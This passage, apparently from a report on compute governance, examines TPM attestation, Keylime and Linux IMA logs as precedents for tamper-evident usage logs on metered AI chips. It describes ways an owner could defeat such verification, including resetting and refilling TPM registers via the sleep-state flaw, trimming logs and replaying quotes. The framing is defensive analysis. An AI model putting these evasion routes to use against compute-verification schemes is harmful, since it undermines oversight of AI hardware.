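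More frequent quotes would narrow the gap. In an IETF draft, Birkholz, Voit and Pan (2025) describe how a verifier can subscribe to a stream of attestation events instead of requesting each one. Fedorkow and colleagues note that streaming could also tie the time of an event to the time of its attestation, which their own procedure does not do.

### Keeping evidence for later auditors

An inspector may want to know what a chip was doing months earlier, but the exchange described so far convinces only the verifier that took part in it. Keylime normally overwrites the evidence from each check when it runs the next one. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a version, then experimental, that stores enough evidence for someone else to repeat the check later.

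It keeps three kinds of record:

- the quotes, with the logs that go with them;
- the policies in force at the time, including the reference values;
- the pairing of each TPM's endorsement key with its attestation key.

The quotes and logs need no special protection, because the TPM's signature would expose any change. Policies do need it, because whoever wrote a policy could later change it to make a bad result look acceptable. Keylime therefore records signatures for the policies and the key pairings in Rekor, a transparency log, which is a ledger designed so that nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. An auditor checks the stored policy and pairing against Rekor, verifies the quote with the attestation key, checks the logs against the quote and then applies the policy. The result should match that of the original check. The auditor can also apply a stricter policy, or find out when a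 machine first ran a program that was later found to be flawed.

Red Hat argues that the auditor no longer has to trust the verifier that collected the evidence. If the verifier had replaced a quote that showed a problem with a copy of an earlier one, the same nonce would appear twice and the TPM's clock would be out of sequence. The auditor still has to trust the registrar, the part of Keylime that records which attestation key belongs to which TPM. The registrar chose the secret for the decryption test and could have written down the right answer itself, so a transcript of the test doesn't prove to anyone else that a TPM took part. If the registrar turns out to have been compromised, Rekor can at least help establish which records depended on it.

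If the manufacturer certified the attestation key, as manufacturers of network equipment do, there would be no need for a registrar, because an auditor can check the manufacturer's signature years later. The auditor would still depend on the manufacturer, whoever signed the policies, the transparency log, and the software or meter that made the measurements.

When the chip's owner runs the verifier, the owner chooses the nonces, so they no longer prove to an outsider when the TPM signed a quote. The TPM's clock doesn't prove this either, because it counts only the time that the TPM has had power, and the owner can reset it to zero by clearing the TPM. An auditor could require each nonce to include a random number that a public body had just published, which would show that the quote was signed after the number came out. If the owner also had to enter a hash of each quote in a transparency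 log within an hour, the entry would show that the quote existed by the time it was logged. The auditor could then spot missing quotes as gaps in the schedule.

Evidence for an arms-control style agreement might have to last for decades, and in that time someone may build a quantum computer that can forge today's signatures. The latest TPM specification includes a quantum-resistant signature method, ML-DSA (Milburn, 2026, *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*), but most TPMs already in use will keep signing with the older methods. Recording a hash of each quote in a transparency log would help here too, because a forger who broke the signing key in 2045 could not insert a new quote among the 2026 entries, provided the log itself had stayed secure.

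## How does Linux IMA keep such a log on a running machine?

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, logs the programs, libraries and scripts that a machine loads after startup, which a boot log does not include. It keeps logging for as long as the machine runs, which may be months for a server. That makes IMA a closer precedent for a compute usage log than measured boot alone.

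### The 2004 design

IMA began as a research project at IBM. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) wanted to extend measured boot to everything that runs after startup. The TPM standards of the time stopped at the boot loader. Going further was harder because an operating system loads files in no fixed order, so the TPM register that records them has no single expected value. It also loads files so often that hashing every file at every use would slow the machine down.

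Sailer and colleagues dealt with the first problem by keeping an ordered list of measurements in kernel memory and using the TPM register only to protect that list. They dealt with the second by having the kernel record which files it had already measured. Before a new program runs, the kernel hashes its file, adds the hash to the list and extends the register.

The kernel can detect when it is loading a program or a shared library, because it has to mark the memory as executable, but it cannot distinguish a script from any other file that a program reads. The group therefore modified bash, the program that runs most Linux startup scripts, to request a measurement from the kernel before running each script. Other interpreters, such as Perl and Java, would have needed the same change.

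IMA's designers did not try to measure some data. Their example was an online bookshop whose server takes customers' requests and keeps a database of orders. A verifier cannot know what hash to expect for the orders, so it has to judge them by the programs that wrote them. It would likewise have to judge the figures in a compute usage log by the metering source that produced them.

In a test, the group attacked its own machine with a rootkit, a package of tools that hides an intruder. Record 110 in the list held the hash of the genuine system logging program. After the attack, record 525 held a different hash for a program with the same name, and record 110 was still in the list.

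The lists were short. A desktop machine accumulated 500 to 600 records in about a week, and a typical web server about 250. Terra, another research system, hashed a disk block by block and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte virtual machine. When a block changed, its hash gave a verifier little information about what was different.

Sailer and colleagues also timed the mechanism on a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz Pentium processor, using a two-byte file so that hashing took almost no time.

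| What the kernel finds | Time added |
|---|---|
| A file it has measured and nobody has since opened for writing | 0.08 microseconds |
| A file that may have changed, but whose hash is already in the list | About 2.5 microseconds |
| New content, which needs a new record and an extend | About 5,400 microseconds |

The TPM accounts for nearly all the time in the last row. Hashing ran at about 80 megabytes a second, so a one-megabyte program added about 13 milliseconds. Users did not notice any slowdown because more than 99.9% of all requests fell in the first row, and 500 extends spread over a week take less than three seconds in total.

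If both figures held for the same machine, 500 new records would imply more than 500,000 requests. At 5.4 milliseconds per extend, extending the register for every request would have kept the TPM busy for at least 45 minutes. That TPM could have handled at most about 180 entries a second. One entry a minute from a metered AI chip would be no burden, but one for every small task could easily be too many, in which case the logger would have to combine them first.

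### What the kernel does today

IMA is now a standard part of Linux, and it has three functions. According to IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, one of them measures files for a remote verifier, as measured boot does. Another, called appraisal, blocks files that lack a valid signature or hash, as Secure Boot does. The third adds file hashes to the machine's ordinary audit log. Only measurement needs a TPM, and it works as follows:

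1. A program tries to run or open a file, and the kernel compares the request with its policy, a list of rules about what to measure.
2. If a rule applies, and the kernel has not already measured the file in its present state, it hashes the contents.
3. The kernel makes a record that includes this hash and the file's name, and hashes the record.
4. If the record is new, the kernel adds it to the list and extends its hash into a PCR, normally PCR 10.
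5. The program gets access to the file.

In the 2004 version, the list included each file's name, but the measurement did not cover it, so anyone able to edit the list could have changed the name. Today the hash also covers the name, so a verifier can notice an approved program under an unexpected name, for example if someone has given the command that moves files the name of the one that deletes them.

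The policy determines what the log covers. Venkataramanan (2025), in *[RFC v1 0/1] Implement IMA Event Log Trimming*, uses a test policy with two rules, one that records files opened for reading in PCR 10 and one that records files opened for writing in PCR 11. With a narrower policy, the same work on the same machine would produce a shorter log that matches the registers equally well. A verifier therefore needs to know which policy was in force before it can conclude anything from a missing record. On machines that did not require a signed policy, an administrator could load new rules without leaving a record of them. In August 2026, IMA's developers committed changes that allow the kernel to log both the submitted policy text and the policy that takes effect.

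The first record in the list is the boot aggregate, a hash of the values in PCRs 0 to 9. It ties the later records to one startup. A verifier that has checked the boot log can compute the aggregate and compare it with the record. If they differ, the list belongs to a different startup or someone has altered it.

The kernel can compute the aggregate only if the TPM is working when IMA starts. On some machines the TPM's driver loads too late, so IMA reports that it found no TPM and runs without one, leaving no register to protect the list. The August 2026 changes include an option to start IMA slightly later on such machines. This option gives the first record a different name, so a verifier can tell that IMA started late and may have missed some early files.

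### Files that change while the kernel measures them

A hash is only useful if the program reads the same contents that the kernel hashed. IMA watches for two situations in which the contents may differ, which the developers call "open writers" and "time of measure, time of use". "Open writers" means that a program opens a file for reading while another still has it open for writing. "Time of measure, time of use" means that a program opens a file for writing while another is still reading the version that the kernel measured.

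IMA calls both of these violations. It lists each one with zeros in place of the record's hash, and the kernel extends the register with a fixed value of all ones. A verifier that knows this rule can still recompute the register and tell which file's contents are uncertain. The 2004 design instead extended the register with a random number and discarded the number, so the machine failed every check until it restarted.

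Violations often have harmless causes. In the IMA documentation's example, someone searches the machine's audit log, which another program is constantly writing to. A compute usage log would also always be open for writing, so hashing the whole file from time to time would protect it poorly. Hashing each entry once, when the logger has finished writing it, avoids this problem.

IMA also does not detect changes to a program in memory after the first access. The record identifies the file the machine loaded, so a verifier has to assume the running program stayed the same.

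### One record for a thousand runs

If a user runs an unchanged program a thousand times, the list will normally contain one record of it. The kernel marks the file as measured and does not measure it again on later runs. It also keeps a table of the hashes of all its records and does not add a record identical to an earlier one.

This suits IMA's purpose, because a verifier checking whether a machine has run anything dangerous needs to see each program only once. But the list can't show how often a program ran, for how long, or whether it ran at all in the past month. A training program would leave the same record whether it ran for ten minutes or ten weeks.

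The order of the records also reflects only the first use of each version of a program. Suppose that a machine runs version A of a program, then version B under the same name, and then version A again. The third run adds no record, because A's record is already in the table. The list shows A followed by B, so a verifier might wrongly conclude that B is still in use.

Someone who builds a kernel can disable the table, and returning to version A would then produce a third record. The kernel would still skip files it has cached measurements for, so the number of records would not equal the number of runs.

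The verifier of a compute usage log wants to count repeated entries. If two successive hours produced identical entries, a logger that suppressed duplicates would count them as one. Putting a sequence number or a time in every entry would prevent this by making each entry different. The log would then grow with time, whereas Sailer and colleagues' lists stayed short because they grew only with the variety of software.

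### Why the list outgrew its place

The kernel keeps IMA's list in memory, where any verifier's software can request it, and until 2026 Linux had no way to remove a record. Sailer and colleagues had already recognized that someone could make the list grow without limit by repeatedly changing program files. They suggested a maximum length, after which the kernel would keep extending the register but stop storing records. The machine would continue to run, but verifiers could no longer match its list to its register.

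The log's growth became a practical problem for operators with broad policies. Venkataramanan of Microsoft cites policies that "measure everything" and restarts that carry the list over from one kernel to the next. The problem would be worse for a compute usage log kept in the same way. At one 200-byte entry per chip per minute, a server with eight AI chips would add about 840 megabytes a year.

The verifier needs all the records to recompute the register, so the kernel can't just delete old ones. Venkataramanan proposed in November 2025 that the kernel save a new starting value whenever it deletes records. A program would recompute the register up to some point in the list and give the result to the kernel. The kernel would work through the list itself until it reached the same value, delete the records up to that point, and keep the value as the starting value for next time.

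With the toy register, the kernel could delete the entries for 12 and 5 hours and save the value they produced, 28. The remaining entry of 30 hours takes the register from 28 to 8, its current value. A verifier that had already checked the deleted entries against 28 loses nothing. One that arrives later can still check the last step, but it can count only 30 of the 47 hours of use.

### The argument over trimming

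The developers argued over two designs for trimming the list on their public mailing lists until June 2026. Microsoft's engineers soon moved to a simpler version of their own design, which Chen (2025), in *[PATCH 0/1] Trim N entries of IMA event logs*, put forward in December 2025. In this version, a program works out a number N and tells the kernel to delete the first N records. Roberto Sassu of Huawei proposed staging, in which the kernel moves the whole list aside in one quick step and starts an empty one for new records. A program then saves the old list without time pressure before telling the kernel to delete it.

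Microsoft's engineers wanted to trim the list exactly where the latest quote ended. As Lakshmi Ramasubramanian described it, a program would send the quote and the records to the verifier, wait until the verifier had processed them, and then delete those records. Records made after the quote would stay in the kernel for the next check. Bottomley (2025), in *[PATCH 1/1] IMA event log trimming*, supported this, because splitting the log between two places makes mistakes more likely. If the kernel moved records out at arbitrary points, every Linux distribution would also have to agree on where to store them and how to number the pieces.

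Sassu thought the kernel should act as a buffer and offload its records as fast as possible. Users would disagree about where to cut the log, and ordinary programs could handle those differences. It did not matter for security whether the kernel or another program held the list, since its integrity could only be checked against the TPM.

Each side also claimed to be faster. The kernel has to lock the list while cutting it, and cannot add new records until it is unlocked. In December 2025, Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, saw the length of this lock as the main difference between the two designs, and Zohar (2025), in *[PATCH V2 1/1] IMA event log trimming*, gave the advantage to Sassu's, which only had to swap one list for another. By the following spring, Sassu had added deletion of N records as a second option and, at Chen's suggestion, made the kernel find the cutting point before locking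 the list. Chen replied to Sassu, in *[PATCH v5 00/13] ima*, that this option now held the lock for the shortest possible time and needed about half as much code as the swap, so there was no good reason to keep the swap.

Zohar objected to Microsoft's approach more because it could lose records than because of speed. When Bottomley described removing measurements that were "of no further use" to the user, Zohar (2025) objected to the phrase in the same thread, because a second verifier might need the complete list after the first had finished with it. In May 2026, Zohar (2026) replied to Ramasubramanian that trimming the log exactly at the quote seemed necessary only if nobody was saving the records. The feature was meant to free memory, not to drop records and break attestation. Zohar accepted the option as a concession to Microsoft's environment but did not recommend it.

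That reasoning applies to a usage log. A cloud company that checks its own machines can discard a record once its verifier has approved it, but an AI developer might answer to a regulator this year and to an international inspectorate in five years. The inspectorate could not add up records that the regulator had allowed the developer to delete.

### What Linux adopted

The kernel's developers adopted both options. Zohar's *[GIT PULL] integrity* (2026) submitted them to Linus Torvalds on 18 June 2026 for Linux 7.2. The changes appear in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3* (2026), the source code of a test version, and kernel.org now has a manual page for the feature. Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling* (2026) dates the final release to 16 August 2026.

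According to the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*, both options are restricted to processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. Only one process at a time can open the list for such changes, and nobody can read it while it is open this way. This prevents the list from being cut short while someone is reading it.

| | Staging with prompt | Staging and deleting |
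|---|---|---|
| What the kernel removes | The whole current list | The first N records |
| When it deletes them | After the program confirms | At once |
| Records newer than the quote | The program must store them for the next check | They stay in the kernel |
| Main risk | The program loses or misorders the pieces | Two programs each ask for the same N, and the kernel deletes twice as many |

After deleting a record, the kernel normally keeps its hash so that it can still recognise duplicates. An administrator who needs more memory can have the kernel discard the hashes too, but only with the first option. The same file can then appear once in each exported piece of the list, so the number of records for a program would depend partly on how often someone had exported the list. This is another reason not to treat the number of records as a count of how often the program was used.

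### Who has to keep the records?

Once a record has left the kernel, another program has to store it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this can be the attestation agent, which is the program that answers verifiers, or a separate system service. That program must join the exported pieces in the right order and present them as one list. The documentation advises keeping all the old records on the machine for other verifiers, even if the current verifier needs only new ones.

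The TPM would expose forgery, but it cannot recover lost records. On 21 May 2026, Zohar (2026) warned that records are lost permanently if nobody stores them durably before the kernel deletes them, and asked that deletion be treated as experimental until a trusted service exists to store them. Sassu had proposed enabling the feature by default, but at Zohar's request it is off unless whoever builds the kernel enables it.

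A machine that has lost some records fails verification. Lumen (2025), in *[PATCH 1/1] IMA event log trimming*, pointed out that after an unexpected trim, the operator sees only this failure, which could equally mean that someone had tampered with the list. In an earlier debate, *[RFC V2] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, developers had discussed ways to signal a trim, including a count of all records that never resets to zero and a special record to mark each trim.

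The owner of a metered AI chip might prefer an unexplained failure to a true record, and could blame the failure on a full disk or a faulty script. A running count inside the protected log would at least show how many entries were missing. Sending a copy of the entries to someone else before deleting them would be better still, because no single party could then lose them.

### Restarting into a new kernel

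Linux can replace its kernel without restarting the hardware, using a feature called kexec. The old kernel loads the new one into memory and jumps to it, which skips the firmware's slow startup. This doesn't reset the TPM, so PCR 10 keeps its value, but the new kernel starts with fresh memory and would have no list of the records that produced that value. The old kernel must therefore pass on its list, and the new one adds its own records to the end. If the kernel was built without the option to pass on the list, no available log can reproduce the value in PCR 10.

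The policy can also have the old kernel measure the new kernel, its first files and its startup options. A verifier can then see in one list what ran before the switch, which kernel took over and what ran afterwards.

A long time may pass between loading the new kernel and starting it. According to the IMA documentation, the running kernel copies the list at loading, so later records are lost and the list may no longer match the register. Newer kernels reserve extra memory for records that arrive after loading, then stop measuring and copy the list just before starting the new kernel. Programs can still run in the short time between the end of measuring and the start of the new kernel, and the list will not show what they did.

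Staging complicated the handover, because a kexec may happen after a program has set records aside but before it has deleted them. The old kernel then passes on the staged records first and the current ones second, which preserves the order. If a program tries to delete records after the handover has begun, the kernel refuses, and the program can tell from the refusal that it should not save those records a second time. The old kernel does not pass on records that the program exported and deleted earlier. They exist only where the program put them, and without them no new verifier can recompute PCR 10 until the next hardware restart.

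## How well have these logs served verifiers in practice?

Boot logs reliably match the registers on machines that nobody is attacking. Verifiers have had much more trouble deciding what a correct log should contain, because software updates keep changing the contents. There is less evidence about machines whose owners want to deceive the verifier, and the nearest deployed example is in video games.

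### Recording the TPM's traffic

A verifier recomputes register values from a log and compares them with a quote, but both the log and the quote reach it through the machine under test. Lacko and Švenda wanted an independent record of what a computer sends to its TPM. They considered attaching probes to the wires between the two, but that requires physical access to each machine. Tracing commands inside the operating system would miss those sent before the system loads, and malware with enough privileges could interfere with the tracing. People have mathematically proved individual components correct, but nobody has done so for the whole startup of an ordinary PC.

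The tool TPMSpy copies every command that a virtual machine sends to its TPM. The TPM is simulated in software, so the commands pass through a channel between two programs on the host, where TPMSpy copies them. The software inside the virtual machine needs no changes, so the method also works on Windows, whose source code is closed. After startup, scripts fetch the event log from the virtual machine and compare it with the copied commands.

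Lacko and Švenda mainly tested systemd, the program that starts services on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and most other major Linux distributions. They could compare its behaviour with a written description because its developers document which registers it extends. They tested versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, starting each one 1,000 times on NixOS, a distribution that makes old versions easy to rebuild.

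The event logs agreed with the captured commands. If mismatches happened at random, 1,000 starts without one would put their rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.3% would give a fleet of 10,000 machines 30 mismatched logs each time it restarted. The virtual machines also used open-source firmware, whereas hardware makers usually write their own and keep the code secret. Lacko and Švenda recorded the firmware's measurements but did not judge whether they were correct, because no documentation was precise enough to check them against. TPMSpy also can't detect a component that no software measured, because it captures only the commands that reach the TPM.

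### Records in three places

The comparison with systemd's documentation went less well. Its boot loader had been extending PCR 8 with the kernel's startup options since version 230, in 2016, but the developers did not document this until version 248, in 2021. In the years between, a careful verifier would have found a measurement that nobody had explained and would have had to trace it through the source code. Later versions moved some measurements and added others:

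| systemd version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 248 | The developers first document the boot loader's use of PCR 8 |
| 251 | The boot loader switches from PCR 8 to PCR 12 |
| 252 | Other components start to extend PCR 11 on machines with a unified kernel image, which bundles the kernel with its options and first files |
| 253 | PCR 15 can cover encrypted disks, if the administrator asks for it |
| 254 | PCR 15 also covers the machine's identity and file systems |
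| 255 | Measurements that systemd makes after the kernel has started get their own log file |

The last change matters most to a verifier. On Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image, the main event log held only the measurements made early in startup. IMA kept its records for PCR 10 in a separate file in the kernel, and systemd kept its later records for PCRs 11 and 15 in a third place. Before version 255, systemd wrote those records only to the system's general journal.

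A verifier that collected only the main log would fail to reproduce all three registers, as if someone had deleted entries. An operator might then stop checking those registers and miss whatever checking them could have revealed. The specification for a compute usage log would need to include the location of every record.

In the same Fedora test, Lacko and Švenda expected from the documentation to find the kernel's startup options in PCR 12 and file system details in PCR 15, but neither appeared. The measurement of the disk's encryption key appeared only after they added a startup option. They found no single pattern of register use across the systems they tested, so a verifier has to study each system separately.

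### Updates change the correct answer

Verifiers have to keep their reference values up to date. A security fix changes the hash of the program it repairs, so a newly patched machine produces a measurement that the verifier doesn't recognise. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* explains how to generate a boot policy from a machine's current state, but warns that the policy is very strict and that the machine will fail attestation after any kernel or system update.

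Suppose an operator updates 10,000 machines over a week to fix a flaw. The operator has to allow both the old and new hashes during that week, because otherwise machines running one of the two versions would fail verification. The operator then has to remove the old hash, or a machine could return to the flawed version and still pass.

Small error rates matter when a verifier checks many machines. A verifier that checks 10,000 machines every hour makes 240,000 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 wrongly fails a machine, staff will have two or three false alarms to investigate every day, and may start to assume that every alarm is false.

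Operators can avoid alarms by checking fewer files. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* describes an allowlist of approved files and an excludelist of files and folders whose changes Keylime should ignore. IMA still measures the excluded files, so a later auditor with a stricter policy could check their records in the log. If the operator had instead told the kernel not to measure those files, the log would have no records of them.

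These problems persist even though the software is mature. Sturmann and Peters (2025), Red Hat engineers who work on Keylime, told a conference that gaps remained in real deployments. They said that remote attestation is feasible only if operators have accessible ways to generate policies, understand results and handle updates.

### The Illinois experiments

Researchers at the University of Illinois tested Keylime and IMA in a simulated deployment and found problems that could lead a verifier to pass a machine it should fail. One of the researchers, Wang, described the problems on the IMA developers' mailing list on 13 February 2025 and asked whether anyone was working on them.

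Two shortcuts, each reasonable on its own, could together let a file escape Keylime's checks. Keylime's excludelist makes it ignore files in certain folders, and IMA does not measure a file again when someone moves it within the same file system. If a file was first measured in an excluded folder and then moved elsewhere, Keylime might therefore ignore the only record of it. IMA's maintainers replied that IMA was never meant to guarantee a file's location. They cared about the content that a program reads, wherever it comes from. An earlier attempt to protect folders had stalled.

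The group also described a case where a machine goes back to an old version of a program and IMA adds no new record. A maintainer objected that an update normally creates a new file, which IMA measures on first use, but the group replied that they had seen this happen in their own tests.

The maintainers accepted that IMA needed a way to detect such a return, perhaps by recording which programs were out of date, but they had no good solution yet. They had also discussed letting each measurement expire after a set time, so that the kernel would measure the file again. Nobody had written the code, and they invited the researchers to write it.

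The group's other complaint was that IMA can miss scripts. IMA measures a script that a user runs directly, but if the user starts an interpreter and gives it the script, the log might show only the interpreter. Sailer and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2004 and modified one interpreter to get around it. The maintainers pointed to a feature that had just been accepted for Linux 6.14, which lets any interpreter have the kernel check a script before running it, so that IMA can measure the script. Each interpreter's developers still have to adopt the feature.

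The Illinois group published its results with IBM Research in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), the experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation, and identified five weaknesses that would let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. Operators can reduce these problems by generating policies dynamically, but Sasaki and colleagues note that verification still depends on continuous online monitoring.

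That dependence would be awkward for a compute usage log, because a verifier would need reference values for the software that writes the log, though not for the entries. An operator that monitors its own servers can see that an update is under way and correct the policy within minutes. A foreign inspectorate might not know which updates to expect, and would have to take the chip owner's word that a failed check was harmless.

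### Faults in the verifier

Verifier software can also have flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37443* (2026) describes one in Keylime's "push" mode. The verifier used a fixed nonce instead of a random one, so someone who controlled a monitored machine could collect valid quotes, compromise the machine, and then present the old quotes. The fix is to generate a new random nonce for every check.

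Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:2298* (2026) fixed a different fault, in which Keylime did not properly authenticate the programs that connected to it, so someone without permission could carry out administrative operations. Neither flaw involved a broken TPM or a weak hash function. Parties to an agreement that relied on usage logs would have to inspect the verifier's code as carefully as the chip.

### Who uses attestation at scale

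Microsoft's check on Azure hosts, described earlier, is one of the largest uses of boot logs. The company chooses the firmware, schedules the updates and writes the policy, so it can prepare new reference values before a machine needs them.

Keylime covers more of a machine's activity, and its documentation says that it can check boot logs, IMA logs and the PCRs directly. An operator might use the result to decide whether to let a program connect to a service, or whether to release the key to an encrypted data store. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the state of Massachusetts made Keylime a core part of its cloud security and IBM later adopted it.

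Red Hat supports Keylime in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and SUSE publishes instructions for using it on SUSE Linux Micro. The guide from SUSE (2025) makes turning on IMA a separate step, so a machine that runs Keylime may still report only on its startup. The number of installations is therefore a poor measure of how much is being checked.

Keylime can react quickly when its policy is right. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on a server's list of approved software. Keylime detected the violation in under a second and signaled the other servers to stop accepting that server's encryption key. Within about three seconds of the violation, the server had lost its protected connections to the rest of the network.

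Such uses are still less common than TPMs themselves. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026) reviewed 110 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found only limited adoption of hardware-based attestation in "zero trust" networks, where a device's access depends on its condition, even though the alternative is to rely on what the device's own software reports.

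### When the player owns the machine

In all these deployments, the operator wants the checks to find any tampering, but a player who cheats at a video game does not. Riot Games has required a TPM and Secure Boot for *Valorant* on Windows 11 since 2021, and Activision has required the same of PC players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* since 2025. Such a requirement provides attestation only if the game company checks a signed quote. Otherwise, the company learns only what software on the player's machine reports.

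Most anti-cheat systems rely on a kernel driver that scans memory during play. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) cites an audit in which two of four such systems behaved indistinguishably from rootkits. Linux players often can't use these drivers, so they can't play many competitive games. The paper's prototype replaces the driver with a TPM quote and an IMA log.

When the player starts an online session, the prototype pauses the game's connection to the online service and answers the server's nonce with a quote over six PCRs and a summary of the IMA log. If the server finds the expected software, it issues a temporary pass and the session begins. The nonce expires after 30 seconds.

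The summary is a Merkle tree. A common way of building such a tree repeats the last hash whenever a level has an odd number of hashes, so a log with entries A, B, C gets the same root as one with entries A, B, C, C. Gedela and Yaswanth prevent this by including each entry's position in its hash. A compute usage log built as a tree would need the same protection, because an extra copy of the last hour's entry could otherwise leave the root unchanged.

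On a desktop PC with a firmware TPM, the first check took about 15 seconds, including 12 to read the log and build the tree. The log had about 8,000 entries, which Gedela and Yaswanth consider realistic for a desktop that has been running for a few hours. Sailer and colleagues' desktop took a week to reach 600 entries. Later checks reused the earlier hashes and took about three seconds, most of it spent waiting for the TPM's signature.

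### What 500 detections can show

Gedela and Yaswanth scripted 500 sessions on this PC, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering:

- replacing the game's program file;
- cutting entries from the IMA log;
- duplicating entries in the log;
- reusing an old nonce;
- substituting a simulated TPM for the real one.

The server rejected all 500. This shows that the basic checks work together, including the check of the endorsement certificate, which distinguishes a real TPM from an imitation. But running one script 100 times mostly repeats the same test, so the experiment is closer to five tests than to 500. TPMSpy's repeated starts were more informative, because the timing of events can vary from one start to the next.

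All 500 sessions also involved tampering, so a server that rejected every player would have had the same perfect score. The result therefore doesn't show how often honest players would be rejected. That could happen often on Linux, where many enthusiasts compile their own kernels or add their own signing keys, because the prototype's strict settings would reject them. Gedela and Yaswanth call this conflict the greatest non-technical obstacle to their approach.

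In a separate trial, Gedela and Yaswanth attacked a demonstration game. The prototype stopped four attacks that involved altered files, old evidence or a simulated TPM. It missed both attacks that changed the game in memory after it had started, as they had predicted from the way IMA works. They recommend restricting what even an administrator can do to a running process. They did not test commercial cheats, whose developers are paid to get past such defences.

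The prototype's threat model allows the attacker full administrative control of the machine. But Gedela and Yaswanth acknowledge that an attacker who can run arbitrary code in the kernel could alter IMA and falsify its entries. The system therefore depends on the attacker being unable to change the kernel after startup. Sasaki and colleagues state the same assumption for their design, which also relies on IMA, and exclude attacks on the kernel from their analysis.

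That assumption may be good enough for a game. A missed cheat spoils a match, and the company can use other evidence to ban the player later. The assumption is harder to accept for a metered AI chip if the owner's staff control the kernel that writes the log. Gedela and Yaswanth also exclude physical attacks on the connection to the TPM, and none of their scripted attempts involved resetting a register.

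## How can a register be reset and refilled, and how would a verifier know?

Software needs no secret to extend a PCR, and anyone who controls a machine can read its event log. If that person could reset the registers to zero while the machine kept running, they could extend them with the measurements from a healthy startup and get the same final values. The TPM would sign those values with a fresh nonce, and the verifier would find that the log matched the registers and the signature was valid. A nonce doesn't stop this kind of replay attack, because the TPM produces a new quote from the old measurements.

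Measured boot is therefore safe only if the TPM resets when the whole machine does, and at no other time. After a full restart, the root of trust for measurement runs first and extends the registers before any other software can. *OSLO* (Kauer, 2007) lists three conditions for trusting a chain of hashes: nobody can reset the registers without passing control to trusted code, nobody can replace the first code to run, and no code runs unmeasured.

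The toy register from earlier held 8 after entries of 12, 5 and 30 hours. If the owner could reset it and then extend it with only 12 and 5, it would hold 28, and a log showing 17 hours would match it. With a boot log, the attacker has to use real measurements from a healthy machine, because the verifier compares them with reference values. A compute usage log has no reference values, so the owner could make up any plausible history.

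### A maintenance feature in early TPMs

Kauer discovered in July 2004 that software could reset a version 1.1 TPM without restarting the computer. This maintenance feature returned the registers to their default values, so someone could then reproduce any register value, and a remote party could not detect this. The discovery did little harm at the time because no product used version 1.1 chips for remote attestation or for sealing, which means storing a secret that the TPM releases only when chosen registers hold chosen values.

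Other TPMs had different interfaces, so Kauer tried resetting several electrically, each on a plug-in board, and again found all the registers at their defaults. Kauer presumed the method would work on any TPM. Kauer acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group did not claim to protect against hardware attacks, but some uses of the TPM treat the device's owner as the adversary. Kauer's example was copy protection for films and music, and metering the use of an AI chip would be another.

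Kauer's fix was to use the dynamic root of trust, the launch that takes place on a running machine and uses the higher-numbered registers. An ordinary reset sets PCR 17 to all ones. Only a special processor instruction can set it to zero, and the processor then immediately extends it with the hash of the code it is about to run. Someone who resets only the TPM leaves PCR 17 at all ones and cannot produce any value extended from zero, so a verifier can detect the reset.

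To show that this was practical, Kauer wrote a boot loader that used AMD's version of the instruction. It had about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 19,600 for GRUB, a common boot loader, so a verifier had much less code to trust.

### A gap in the rules for sleep

Kauer's electrical reset required someone to open the computer. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reported one that required only software. When a PC goes into its usual sleep state, the memory stays on but the TPM loses power. The operating system should first have the TPM save its registers, and the firmware should have the TPM restore them when the machine wakes. This arrangement depends on the operating system's cooperation, but a verifier wants to detect an attacker who has taken over the operating system and has no reason to cooperate.

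The TPM 1.2 specification dealt with a missing saved state by making the TPM stop working until the machine restarted. Under the TPM 2.0 specification, the TPM returned an error and the firmware was expected to take "corrective action", which the specification did not define. The affected machines ended up with a working TPM whose registers were empty and a compromised operating system that had never stopped running.

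Han and colleagues tested 11 PC and motherboard configurations from six manufacturers. They could reset the registers on all six configurations with TPM 2.0 and on none of the five with TPM 1.2. Four of the TPM 1.2 chips stopped working, as their specification required, and the fifth kept its values. One Dell model was tested with both TPM versions and identical firmware, and only the TPM 2.0 version was vulnerable. This suggests that the vulnerability came more from the newer specification than from any one manufacturer.

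On one of the six, a Gigabyte machine, the reset worked but the refilled registers did not match the healthy values, because the firmware's log listed measurements that the firmware had never extended. This fault protected the machine only by accident, and it would also have made an honest owner's log fail recomputation on a machine that nobody had tampered with. Lacko and Švenda's tests on open-source firmware could not have revealed such a fault.

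Han and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS, and Intel and Dell were preparing firmware patches when the paper appeared. The official US vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2018-6622 Detail* (2018), says the flaw affects all firmware makers who adopt "a certain realistic interpretation of an obscure portion" of the specification. Each of these makers had to patch its own models, which Han and colleagues expected to take a long time. Until then, an owner could turn off the sleep state if the firmware allowed it. For the longer term, Han and colleagues proposed that a TPM 2.0 with nothing to restore should stop working, as a TPM 1.2 did. A verifier could also recognise a TPM that had stopped working in this way.

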